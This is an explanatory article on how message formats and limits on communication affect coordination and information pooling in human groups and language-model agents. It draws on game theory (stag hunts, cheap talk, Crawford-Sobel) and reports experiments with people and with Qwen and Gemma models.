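# How message format and limits on communication shape group decisions by people and AI agents

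## What is being compared: no messages, limited messages and free conversation

Groups usually exchange messages before reaching a decision. The message format is the set of rules on what a message may contain, how long it may be and what form it takes. A committee may allow only a show of hands, a panel of forecasters may exchange numerical estimates, and a jury talks for as long as it needs. Software developers also choose a format when they connect several AI systems to answer a question together. Economists and psychologists have compared formats in laboratory groups for decades, and computer scientists now run similar experiments with groups of AI systems. The outcome can depend on the format and, more basically, on whether the members communicate at all.

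### One decision, run three ways

In a game economists call a stag hunt, four players choose at the same time whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each earns 10 points. If anyone chooses the hare, the hare hunters earn 3 points each and the stag hunters earn nothing. These payoffs come from *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), which tested AI programs, though people can play the same game.

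In the first case, nobody can send messages, so each player has to guess what the others will do. Hunting the stag has a higher average payoff than taking the hare only if the chance that all three others hunt the stag is above 30 per cent. If they decide independently, each of them has to be about 67 per cent likely to hunt it. A player who wants the stag and knows that everyone else wants it may still take the hare because they doubt that the others will hunt the stag.

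In the second version, each player sends one message, either "stag" or "hare", to the whole group before choosing. Four messages of "stag" should remove much of the doubt, although players don't have to do what they announced. In the third version, the players talk freely for a few minutes. They can point out that 10 is more than 3, ask a hesitant member why they are unsure, and keep talking until all four agree. The measure of success in each version is the share of groups that catch the stag.

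The message space is the set of messages a sender may send. It contains two messages in the second version and is practically unlimited in the third. A restricted message, such as a stated intention or a number, is one the sender picks from a fixed list or scale, while a free-form message is one the sender writes or speaks in their own words.

All of these messages are cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and do not directly change the payoffs. In *Communication in Games*, a survey chapter on laboratory experiments, Agranov points out that games with cheap talk always have a babbling equilibrium. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a babbling equilibrium, everyone ignores the messages and plays as if nobody had spoken. In theory, then, cheap talk can help or do nothing, and experiments are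 needed to find out which happens with each format.

### The limits a designer can set

When players go from one fixed word to free conversation, they get more possible messages, longer messages, and the chance to reply. If more groups then catch the stag, any of these changes could be the reason, so it helps to examine each limit separately.

Message space and message length are separate limits. The original stag-hunt experiment let each player send any single word, so the messages were very short but the message space was large. A menu of two prepared paragraphs would allow longer messages but give players only two to choose from. A narrow message space may distort what people say as well as limit how much they can say. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* raises the possibility that the exaggeration found in many earlier experiments came partly from restricting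 which messages people could send.

Formats also differ in the number of rounds. A round is one pass in which members send messages and can then revise their answers. A one-shot exchange is stricter, allowing each member at most one message, sent without seeing a reply, before the decision. Speaking order also matters, because members who speak in turn hear the earlier speakers first, and an early opinion can pull later ones towards it. Members who write at the same time avoid this. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), two AI players exchanged messages through software that held back the first message until the second was ready and then showed both.

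The last limit is on who can write to whom. Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, put a manager and two better-informed subordinates in a group and varied this limit separately from the kind of message allowed.

For AI groups, *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) uses "topology" for who receives what, "protocol" for order and timing, and "format" for how a message is expressed and delivered. The paper reviews 141 studies and concludes that researchers mostly pick these settings by convention and rarely compare them.

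It is hard to change one limit on communication without changing anything else. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) gives an example in which one AI program reports to others whether two film directors had the same nationality. The report is written as ordinary prose, as text with labelled fields, and as a machine-readable record, while the task, team, roles and scoring stay the same. But the labelled version also has fields for the sender's confidence and the next step, which the prose lacks, so switching from prose to labels changes the content as well as the layout. Only the switch from labels to the machine-readable record tests layout alone, because both versions carry the same information.

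### The presence effect and the form effect

The presence effect is the difference in outcome between no communication and the most limited format tested. The form effect is the difference in outcome between two formats that both allow communication. When a study compares no communication, one limited format and free conversation, the two effects add up to the total gain from free conversation over no communication. The success rates below are invented.

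| | No messages | One fixed-choice message | Free conversation | Presence effect | Form effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example A | 30% | 35% | 80% | 5 points | 45 points |
| Invented example B | 5% | 90% | 92% | 85 points | 2 points |

In example A, the fixed-choice message adds only 5 points (35 − 30), and free conversation adds another 45 (80 − 35). In example B, a two-word menu adds 85 points (90 − 5), and free conversation adds only 2 more but takes everyone a few minutes.

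An experiment with only two conditions cannot distinguish these situations. Comparing silence with free conversation shows a gain of 50 points in A and 87 in B, even though the format hardly matters in B. Comparing limited messages with free conversation shows gains of 45 and 2, and a careless reader might conclude from the second figure that communication is useless in B. The main experiment of Lorè and colleagues has this limitation, since it compares one-sentence messages with none. It can show that such messages matter, but not whether a single word would have worked as well.

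Brandts and Cooper compared all three conditions: no communication, pre-specified messages and free-form chat. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) made a similar comparison with AI players, using no messages, a single word and a short sentence. The two invented patterns are also plausible. Charness, Feri and colleagues had people play two related games on networks. Restricted messages were quite effective in a stag hunt but had little effect in a more complicated game, where free-form chat worked very well.

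The split between the two effects depends on which limited format the experimenter picks. If the players in example A chose "stag" or "hare" and also ticked one reason from a short list, 70 per cent of groups might succeed. With this as the only limited format, the presence effect would be 40 points and the form effect 10, compared with 5 and 45 in the original, even though the game and players are the same. A statement such as "presence matters more than form" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the formats.

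A message with no relevant content is also worth testing with AI players, because any extra text can alter what they do. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues replaced real messages with unrelated dummy text, which separates the effect of a message's meaning from the effect of receiving any text.

Ceiling effects also make it hard to compare formats. Once 90 per cent of the groups in example B succeed with a fixed-choice message, no other format can add more than 10 points. With a hundred groups in each condition, the standard error of the difference between 90 and 92 per cent is about 4 points, so the data could not distinguish the form effect from zero. The task was probably too easy to reveal a form effect, and a harder version with more players or a higher payoff for hunting hare might reveal one.

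A high starting point can hide the presence effect in the same way. Agranov describes a market experiment in which sellers could gain by jointly keeping prices high. Pairs of sellers often did this without communicating, so talking appeared to help them less than it helped medium-sized groups, even though pairs colluded more often in absolute terms.

### The kinds of task

The purpose of a message depends on the task. A coordination game has several equilibria, and the players need to settle on the same one. In some of these games, such as the stag hunt, players agree on which equilibrium is best, and the only obstacle is doubt about whether the others will choose it. In others, each player prefers a different equilibrium, so they have reason to argue over which to choose.

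Agranov gives the standard definition of a social dilemma: each individual earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. For example, four people can each pay tokens into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each token paid in gives back half a token to the giver and two tokens to the group as a whole. Announcing "I will contribute" does not change these payoffs, so a message has to create some trust or obligation as well as convey a plan.

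In estimation and voting tasks, members usually all want the right answer but differ in their guesses. They may exchange numbers, take a straw poll (a vote that does not count) or discuss. The risk is that members follow each other instead of the evidence. One form of this is withholding, in which a member publicly states the majority's answer while privately believing another.

Groups face a further problem when no member has all the facts. In the classic version, the hidden profile, the evidence everyone has favours a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling what each knows privately. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses an evacuation with three possible destinations. All four members know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the two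 towns have shelter or supplies ready. Only one member knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first town, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, the private facts rule out both towns and leave the hill, which still has a driveway. Members could convey hardly any of this in a one-word message of the kind that can settle a stag hunt.

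When group members reason from shared evidence, they all see the same question, such as a mathematics problem, and a message can only contribute an answer or an argument. In multi-agent debate, the usual AI version, several language models answer a question, read each other's messages and revise their answers over one or more rounds.

In a judged debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a model, decides between them. The debaters don't have to agree, and the debate succeeds if the judge chooses the correct answer.

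### How language-model agents receive messages

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and writes text in response. A language-model agent is a language model with a goal and software that runs it step by step and may give it a memory or tools such as a search engine. In many group experiments, the agent is just a model with a page of instructions.

Such agents communicate only through their prompts. Software copies the text that one agent wrote into the prompt of the next. In the debates run for *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), the prompt for a new round opens with a line introducing the other agents' recent opinions, followed by their full answers, the agent's own previous answer, and an instruction to use all this as advice in answering the question again. The model reads the prompt as one document and cannot access earlier rounds unless the software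 pastes them in.

The message format thus depends largely on which part of an agent's output the software copies to the other agents. The stag-hunt agents wrote out their reasoning step by step before choosing a word, but could broadcast only the word. An agent limited to one-word messages can still reason at length in private, which is one reason to be careful when comparing it with a model that must answer at once.

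### Two baselines

Groups can beat individuals without communicating. If five members each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68 per cent of the time. If five such members hold a discussion, vote, and also score 68 per cent, they have beaten the average member by 8 points but gained nothing from the discussion. The proper no-communication condition for a group that ends with a vote is therefore the same number of members voting on their first answers, which Choi and colleagues treat as a debate with zero rounds. Copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, so they may gain less from voting than in this calculation, but researchers still have to measure that gain before crediting any improvement to the debate.

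Voting is a poor baseline when the evidence is scattered, because most first answers in a hidden profile are wrong by design. The additional baseline here is a full-information control, a single decision-maker who receives all the evidence, which shows what the group could have achieved. When Li and colleagues tested people on the evacuation task and two similar ones, 12.5 per cent of answers were right before discussion and 38.5 per cent after it. People who had every fact from the start got 60.4 per cent right, so discussion closed slightly more than half of the gap that better sharing could be expected to close.

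The control, a lone reader with all the evidence, is a reference point rather than a strict maximum, because that reader can also misjudge the evidence. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, address this with artificial tasks whose best possible answer they can calculate exactly. They compare the group's final decision with that answer and with the decision the same model makes when given all the evidence. They also check which facts the messages delivered. If the necessary facts arrived and the decision was still wrong, a format that allowed more information would not have helped.

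## What a message can carry: probabilities, facts and questions

Group members who are honest, competent and want the same outcome can still decide wrongly if their messages leave out something the others need. If they want different outcomes, listeners also have reason to doubt what they hear, and a richer language may do little to remove that doubt.

### When probabilities are enough

In the simplest task that Chu and Shen gave their agents, a machine has a 50 per cent chance of being faulty. Three agents each see one private sensor, which is right 70 per cent of the time and errs independently of the others. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent, having seen only its own sensor, should report a 70 per cent probability of a fault.

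Averaging the reports gives 70 per cent, which is much too low. A sensor is 7/3 times as likely (0.7 ÷ 0.3) to indicate a fault when there is one as when there isn't, so by Bayes' rule each such reading multiplies the odds of a fault by 7/3. Starting from even odds, three readings raise the odds to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of about 93 per cent. The group can reach this figure without anyone mentioning a sensor, as long as whoever combines the reports multiplies the odds instead of averaging the probabilities.

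Evidence that everyone has seen needs a correction. Suppose the three agents also see a public inspection that is right 75 per cent of the time and indicates a fault. Each agent's odds are now 3 × 7/3, or 7 to 1, and each reports 87.5 per cent. Multiplying the three gives 343 to 1, which is too high because it counts the inspection three times. The remedy is to divide out the extra copies:

joint odds = (product of the *n* reported odds) ÷ (odds from the shared evidence alone)ⁿ⁻¹

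In this example, the odds are 343 ÷ 3², or about 38 to 1, which is a probability of 97 per cent. Chu and Shen call this rule corrected Bayesian pooling. It is exact whenever the private observations are independent of each other given the true state and the shared evidence.

They ran the task on two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Both sizes reported exactly the right individual probabilities, and corrected pooling recovered the right joint probability for all 32 possible patterns of readings. The score was log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is zero for a fully confident correct forecast and about 0.693 for a forecast of 50 per cent. The average loss was 0.440 for corrected pooling, 0.514 for averaging and 0.560 for multiplying without the correction. The agents sent the same kind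 of message in all three cases, so these differences come entirely from the arithmetic done afterwards. If exchanging probabilities works badly, a designer should probably check the arithmetic before changing the message format.

### When probabilities lose the evidence

Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse sent. The two types are equally likely, and the order and the delivery are independent. Whichever type an agent sees, the other connector is the same type half the time, so each agent must honestly report a 50 per cent chance that the delivery matches the order. Pooling the reports still gives 50 per cent. If each agent had named the type it saw, they would have known for certain whether the two matched.

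The sensor readings are independent once the state of the machine is known, as the pooling rule requires. The connector types are independent beforehand, but anyone who learns that they match can work out one from the other. Only the combination of connector types provides evidence, so no individual probability reflects it.

Chu and Shen measure the damage with a quantity they call reporting loss:

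Δ_P = R\*(P\*) − R\*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P\*)

Y is the outcome the group has to predict, here 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. U is all the private evidence combined, and S is the evidence everyone shares. P\* is the list of probabilities that perfectly accurate agents would report, each based on S and that agent's own part of U. R\*(Z) is the lowest average log loss that anyone could achieve knowing S and Z. The last expression is a conditional mutual information. It is how much further uncertainty about Y would fall if someone who knew S and the reports P\* also learned U.

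The two sides are equal because R\*(Z) is the conditional entropy H(Y | S, Z), the uncertainty about Y that remains when S and Z are known. Anyone who knows S and U can calculate P\*, so H(Y | S, U) equals H(Y | S, U, P\*). Subtracting this entropy from H(Y | S, P\*) gives, by definition, the mutual information I(Y; U | S, P\*).

The reporting loss is zero for the sensors. For the connectors it is log 2 − 0, about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) or exactly one bit, which is all of the original uncertainty. A more capable agent cannot reduce this loss, because the definition already assumes perfect reports. In this task, sending probabilities is no better than sending nothing, so a study that used probabilities as its limited format would find no presence effect. Sending facts instead would raise accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent.

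A fuller version of the task adds capacity and temperature. The order and the product each have a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating, with two possible values for each. The product is acceptable if its connector matches the order's and its capacity and temperature rating are high enough. Chu and Shen tested 60 of the 64 combinations on the two Qwen models and on a small Gemma model from Google. With corrected pooling of probabilities, each model got 44 of 60 right. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications to a model that then decided, each got all 60 right.

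The score of 44 out of 60, or 73 per cent, is about what a program would get by rejecting every delivery. Such a program would be right 72 per cent of the time, because 46 of the 64 combinations are unacceptable under the rule just given. Pooling the reports did improve the forecasts, giving a log loss of 0.479 compared with a little under 0.6 for a forecaster with no messages, but it didn't produce more correct decisions.

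The reporting loss can be calculated in advance, so it can be tested as a prediction. In another task, two agents each received a noisy sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit binary code. Whether the digits were equal was an extra clue that neither agent could detect alone. Across nine versions of the task with different reporting losses, the larger Qwen model's measured disadvantage from pooling was within 0.020 nats of the prediction. The predictions were much less accurate for the smaller model. In three versions where the predicted loss fell from 0.393 to 0.074 nats, its measured disadvantage rose from 0.150 to 0.375, because it gave inaccurate probabilities and also made mistakes when it had all the evidence. With a weaker model, the measured gap between two formats therefore includes the model's own errors as well as the loss caused by the format.

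These conditions favour facts, because the agents picked facts by identification number, software copied the values so that no agent could misquote its evidence, and few facts were relevant. The way agents exchanged facts still mattered. Messages could be at most 64 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). When the agents chose facts independently, both Qwen models got all 60 cases right, but when they spoke in turn, the smaller model got 50 right and the larger 53. The turn-taking format gave the first speaker 21 tokens and advised it to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fitted in 19 tokens. Most of the transcripts lacked the order's temperature requirement, and every error occurred in a case where a needed fact was missing. The lower scores are therefore more likely due to an overcautious limit on the first speaker's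 message than to discussion itself.

### Asking before telling

An agent with many facts may not know which one the others need. In the lookup task, one agent has a manual that lists which error codes mean the machine needs a service, and another agent knows which code the machine is showing. If there are 64 codes, naming one takes 6 bits (2⁶ = 64) and the yes-or-no reply takes 1 more, for a total of 7 bits.

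Without a question, the manual holder has to send a message from which the listener could recover any of the 64 entries. That takes on the order of 64 bits, a standard result in communication complexity, the branch of computer science that counts the bits needed to solve a problem when its inputs are divided between parties. The length of this single message grows in proportion to the size of the table, while the number of bits needed for a question and its answer grows only with the logarithm of that size. For 1,024 entries, asking takes 11 bits, compared with on the order of 1,000 without a question. The saving disappears if the manual holder has to speak first.

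Chu and Shen tried this with 100 manuals, half with 16 entries and half with 64. With a limit of 64 tokens, the Qwen models that asked first were right in all 100 cases. When the manual holder instead sent as many rows as would fit, without being asked a question, the models were right in 74. About seven rows fitted, and the right one was among them in only 29 cases, so many of the correct answers must have been guesses between two options. In a control where everyone could see the code from the start, both methods got 100 out of 100. This shows that asking helped because the manual holder learned what to send, not simply because the models ran more times.

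The advantage of asking also depended on how the manual was written. With each row sent as a labelled entry such as "E017=1", a 64-entry manual took 460 tokens. When the limit was raised to 1,024 tokens, the whole manual fitted and asking no longer helped. Asking also stopped helping within the original limit when the researchers wrote the manual in hexadecimal, where one character stands for four yes-or-no entries. A 64-entry manual and the code together then took 28 to 33 tokens. On a sample of 50 manuals, accuracy was 100% with both the single message and the question-and-reply exchange.

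A compressed message can contain everything the reader needs and still be hard to decode. A complete hexadecimal table of 1,024 entries fits within 256 tokens, yet the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly when it read one. Asking first gave 25 of 25 with a limit of 64 tokens. When the researchers reran the reader with identical prompts but raised its allowance for private reasoning from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it also got all 25 right. Three errors in 25 cases are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but the rerun makes it fairly clear that they occurred because the reader needed more reasoning tokens to decode the table.

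Asking first also depends on the model actually sending a question. The Gemma model left the code out of 32 of its 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message. It got 35 right, compared with 37 when a fixed rule sent part of the table. It was always correct in the 16 exchanges where both the code and the right entry arrived. The smaller Qwen model sometimes omitted the question when it had a larger token limit, and the final reader then usually gave a wrong answer with complete confidence.

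Short messages don't necessarily reduce computation either. At the 64-token limit, asking first delivered 28 tokens on average, compared with 61 for the partial table, but it took three runs of the model instead of one. The larger Qwen model processed about 12,200 tokens when asking first, compared with 4,700 for the partial table. With 1,024 entries, asking first took about eight times as much processing as sending the full compressed table. A system designer might reasonably prefer the longer message.

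### When the sender wants a different decision

So far the only obstacles have been space and skill. Suppose a department head knows how much money the department needs next year, somewhere between nothing and $1 million, with every amount equally likely. A finance director sets the budget and wants it to match the need exactly, but the department head wants $50,000 more. If the director believed every stated figure, the head would add $50,000 to the true one. A sensible director would allow for this, the head would then add more, and the head would never settle into reporting the true figure.

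*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a message can reveal in such a situation. Suppose the need is θ, measured from 0 to 1, the budget is *a*, and the bias is *b* = 1/20. The director's loss is (*a* − θ)² and the department head's is (*a* − θ − *b*)². In every equilibrium, the department head in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains θ, so the director chooses the midpoint of that interval.

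The boundaries follow from one condition. A sender whose need lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two midpoints on either side, since otherwise senders just next to the boundary would prefer the other message. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a course on game theory at MIT, derives what this means for consecutive boundaries:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

In other words, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.2. If there are three intervals and the lowest has length *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 0.2) + (*x* + 0.4) = 1, so *x* = 2/15. The boundaries lie at about 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals would require 4*x* + 1.2 = 1, which makes *x* negative, so three is the maximum. More generally, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

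For instance, a department head who needs $133,000 would ideally get $183,000. The bottom message leads to a budget of $67,000 and the middle one to $300,000, both about $117,000 from that ideal. A head with a slightly greater need prefers the middle message. The intervals widen towards the top because every head is tempted to make high claims.

A larger vocabulary does not help, because a message affects payoffs only through the budget it leads to, and two messages that lead to the same budget are synonyms. Any two different budgets in the same equilibrium must also be at least *b* apart. Between them is a need at which the sender is indifferent, and at that need the sender's and receiver's ideal budgets, which are *b* apart, both lie between the two. So the number of distinct budgets is limited whatever language the two people use. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof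 that interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.

The formula shows how much each addition to the vocabulary helps in the best equilibrium. The typical error below is the square root of the average squared error.

| Messages available | Average squared error | Typical error in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0833 | $289,000 |
| Two | 0.0233 | $153,000 |
| Three | 0.0159 | $126,000 |
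| Any larger number, including free text | 0.0159 | $126,000 |

Moving from silence to a choice of two words brings 89 per cent of the possible improvement. A third word brings the rest, and richer formats add nothing more. This is a clear theoretical case of a large presence effect and a small form effect, but it assumes that the two people settle on the most informative equilibrium. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which nobody listens. With quadratic losses, both people do better on average when more information gets through, because the department head's average loss is always the director's plus *b*².

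The subject of a message can matter more than the number of messages. Wolitzky describes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy one, no matter which. The buyer learns nothing from praise for either good, since the seller would offer it regardless. But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. If the value of each good is uniform between 0 and 1, learning which is better raises the buyer's expected value for it from 1/2 to 2/3. If the value of the buyer's alternative is also uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of a sale rises by the same amount. A form that asks only which good is better would thus convey more than a page of description. The seller's honesty may be fragile, because a seller with even a slightly higher margin on one good has a reason to recommend it. Wolitzky doubts whether such equilibria survive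 small changes of this kind.

### What a longer conversation adds

A reply from the finance director can be useful even though the director has no private information. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) characterised the equilibrium payoffs of all two-person games in which one side is better informed and messages do not directly affect payoffs. They found that long conversations can achieve more than a single message.

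The uninformed person's messages help by letting the two people generate a random result together. Suppose each names a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, and they add the numbers and keep the last two digits. If one of them picks at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other does, so neither can rig the outcome. This is called a jointly controlled lottery. The messages must be simultaneous, because someone who heard the other number first could choose the result.

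In an example by Krishna and Morgan, which Wolitzky also presents, the bias is higher, at 1/10. With a single message, the best equilibrium has two intervals with a boundary at 0.3. In the longer conversation, the sender first reveals whether θ is above 0.2, and the two people then hold a lottery that succeeds with probability 5/9. If θ is above 0.2 and the lottery succeeds, the sender also reveals whether θ is above 0.4. If θ is above 0.2 and the lottery fails, the conversation stops and the receiver has to choose the midpoint between 0.2 and 1.

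The risk of failure gives the sender a reason to report honestly at the first step. Without it, a sender at 0.2, whose ideal action is 0.3, would always claim to be higher and get an action of 0.3 after the second message. With the lottery, that claim leads to an action of 0.6 with probability 4/9. The expected loss is 4/9 × 0.09 = 0.04, the same as the loss from the action of 0.1 that follows an honest low report.

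The gain is small. The receiver's average squared error falls by less than 3 per cent, from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and this takes a message, a lottery and another message. A message that sometimes gets lost can have a similar benefit, for the same reason. Other games offer larger gains. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, describes a job candidate who knows which mix of tasks would suit them and an employer who has to assign the work. The candidate can do far better, whatever their preferences, in a conversation that ends at a time neither side can know in advance than in any conversation with a set number of rounds.

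The most useful result in Forges for choosing a format is probably that one message can achieve everything a long conversation could, provided the two people can each observe suitable random signals before they talk. These signals must be correlated with each other but unrelated to the sender's information. In these models, the extra rounds of conversation provide a source of randomness that both sides can trust, and a shared randomising device might provide it more easily. Real conversations have other uses that the models leave out, such as clearing up misunderstandings.

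### Numbers against free text in the laboratory

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* directly tests whether a larger vocabulary conveys more when interests differ. The researchers recruited 74 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, and gave each a fixed role as sender or receiver. In every round, the sender saw a target, a random whole number from −100 to 100, and sent one message. The receiver then chose a number in the same range. Receivers earned more the closer their choice was to the target, and senders earned more the closer it was to the target plus a known shift. The shift was 80 for fifteen rounds and 40 for fifteen more, with new random pairs each time.

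In three of the six sessions, senders chose their message on a slider from −100 to 100. In the other three, they wrote free text. Neither format allowed a reply, so the experiment tests the effect of what a message can express, but not the effect of conversation.

In equilibrium the two formats should be equally informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts correspond to biases of 0.4 and 0.2. With a bias of 0.4, no information can get through, and the receiver should always choose 0 on the original scale. With a bias of 0.2, the best equilibrium has two intervals, with a boundary at −80, and the receiver chooses −90 or 10. This equilibrium needs only two messages, and the slider already offered 201.

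Behaviour was further from the theory when senders wrote text than when they sent numbers with a slider. The correlation between the target and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers, whereas the most informative equilibria would give about 0.37 over the two halves combined. The researchers had suspected that sliders lead senders to reveal too much, because a precise figure leaves little room for the vagueness that the equilibrium requires. If so, text should have brought behaviour closer to the theory.

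A receiver who ignored the messages and always chose 0 would be about 50 points from the target on average. The equilibria described above would reduce this distance to about 45.5. Receivers were 43.6 points off with numbers and 39.0 with text, so numbers did only slightly better than the theory allows, and free text roughly doubled the improvement over silence. The figure for silence is calculated, because the researchers didn't run a condition without messages. They also avoided a simple significance test on these averages because the same people played thirty rounds. In a model that accounted for this repetition, text moved receivers' choices about 13 points further from the equilibrium prediction when the shift was 80. The estimate for the shift of 40 was about 8 points, and its interval included zero.

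The theory did correctly predict that receivers' choices would be closer to the target when the shift was smaller. They were closer by about 13 points with numbers and 17 with text. But the smaller shift always came in the second half of the session, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The messages fit the interval model poorly. Only 4 per cent of the typed messages gave a range, the most natural form for an equilibrium message. About 72 per cent named a specific target or action, 13 per cent used vague language such as "a medium positive number", and 11 per cent contained nothing relevant. Some senders appealed to fairness (16 per cent) or honesty (11 per cent), and a few of them did so while openly asking for a number higher than the true one.

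The numbers senders typed were also more accurate than the numbers on the slider, by about 26 points in the rounds with the larger shift. In those rounds, a target that was 10 points higher raised the average slider message by only 1.6 points, because most senders claimed a high number whatever they had seen. In text, it raised the average by 6.3 points. Part of the difference must come from selection, because senders who wanted to hide a low target could type something empty or vague, while on the slider they had to give a number. Senders did use empty messages more often when the target was low. A precise number may be more believable when the sender could have avoided giving one.

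Senders gained more than receivers from the text box. With the larger shift, senders with a text box earned about $1.16 more than those with a slider, while receivers' earnings barely changed. The share of choices that fell between the receiver's ideal and the sender's rose from about 45 to 62 per cent. In that range, neither can gain without the other losing. Both earn less than they could when the choice falls outside it, and text seems to have helped pairs avoid this more than it helped senders mislead receivers.

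## Coordination games: stated intentions, reasons and free text

Players in a stag hunt all prefer the outcome in which everyone hunts stag. In experiments with people, a one-word message from each player about what they intend to do is sometimes enough to reach that outcome and sometimes makes no difference. The payoffs explain part of this variation, because they determine how much reassurance a player needs and whether someone who plans to hunt hare has a reason to announce "stag".

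### How sure a player has to be

Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, use a two-player stag hunt in which each player earns the following.

| The player's choice | If the other hunts stag | If the other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hare | 8 | 7 |

Suppose a player thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag earns 9*p* on average, while hunting hare earns 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which is 7 + *p*. Stag is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. A player who considers both choices equally likely expects 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare. Two players who move from hare to stag together gain 2 points each, but a player who moves alone loses 7.

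In the four-player game described earlier, a hare hunter earned the same amount whatever the others did. If the two-player game worked the same way, with a 7 in both cells of the bottom row, the threshold would fall to 7/9, or about 78 per cent. A hare hunter would also have no reason to care what the other player did, which affects whether anyone should believe an announcement.

### Doubts about a stated intention

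The economist Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that a single announcement of "stag" should lead both players to hunt stag. If the receiver believes it and hunts stag, the sender earns 9 by doing the same and only 8 by switching to hare. Economists call such a message self-committing, because the sender wants to carry it out if the receiver believes it.

Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the sender may already have decided to hunt hare. This sender earns 8 if the other player hunts stag and 7 otherwise, so has the same reason to say "stag" as an honest stag hunter. If every sender says "stag", the receiver learns nothing from it. Such a message is not self-signalling, meaning that senders want others to believe it even when it is false.

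A message that only some hare hunters would send is still informative. For a receiver, hunting stag is worth the risk only if the odds that the sender will also hunt stag are at least 7 to 1. If the receiver starts from even odds, stag hunters must therefore be at least seven times as likely as hare hunters to send the message. A dislike of lying could produce such a gap, since a hare hunter gains only 1 point by misleading the other player. Ellingsen and Östling report that Farrell and Matthew Rabin later accepted the force of Aumann's argument but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to bring players to the stag.

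Suppose the sender adds a reason, such as "we both get 9 instead of 7". The receiver can already read this in the payoff table, but the reason shows that the sender has compared the two outcomes. That may reassure a receiver who is unsure whether the sender has understood the game. In strict theory, the reason does not answer Aumann's objection, because players who intend to hunt hare could copy it as easily as the word "stag". It helps only if fewer of them would think to use it, or if reading it changes what people want to do.

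Ellingsen and Östling's explanation assumes that players think only a few steps ahead. A level-1 player believes the other player chooses at random and truthfully announces that choice. A level-2 player believes the other is level 1, and so on. Without messages, a level-1 player hunts hare because its average payoff against a random choice is 7.5, compared with 4.5 for stag. Higher-level players expect hare and hunt it too. If one player can send a message, a level-1 sender announces hare and hunts it, but a level-1 receiver hunts whichever animal the message names. A level-2 sender expects this, so it announces stag and hunts it.

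The model also explains why two messages might work better than one. When a level-1 player meets a level-2 player and only one of them can speak, they catch the stag only if the level-2 player is the speaker. When both can speak, the level-2 player always announces stag and the level-1 player follows.

### Stated intentions among people

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, compared no messages, one-way messages and two-way messages in two-person games. According to Ellingsen and Östling's review, no pairs reached the efficient outcome in the stag hunt without messages, while 53 per cent did with one-way messages and 91 per cent with two-way messages. Senders could choose from the same messages in both conditions, so the extra 38 percentage points came from letting the second player send messages too.

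Later experiments in the same review gave much less consistent results. The table shows the percentage of cases where the pair coordinated on the efficient outcome. A dash means the review gives no figure.

| Experiment | No messages | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues (1992) | 0 | 53 | 91 |
| Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), same hare payoff in every case | 2 | – | 70 |
| Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), standard stag hunt | – | – | 19 |
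| Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005) | – | 52 | 34 |
| Duffy and Feltovich (2002) | 61 | 84 | – |
| Charness (2000) | – | 86 | – |

In Clark, Kay and Sefton's first game, taken from Cooper and colleagues, hunting hare pays the same whatever the other player does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by announcing "stag" and Aumann's objection doesn't apply. Two-way messages brought 70 per cent of pairs to the efficient outcome in that game, but only 19 per cent in the standard game, where the objection does apply. This looks like good evidence for Aumann, although the payoffs that create the temptation to mislead can also raise how confident a stag hunter needs to be that the other player will hunt stag. Charness's result of 86 per cent is evidence against Aumann, because he designed his experiment to test Aumann's conjecture and one-way messages still worked well.

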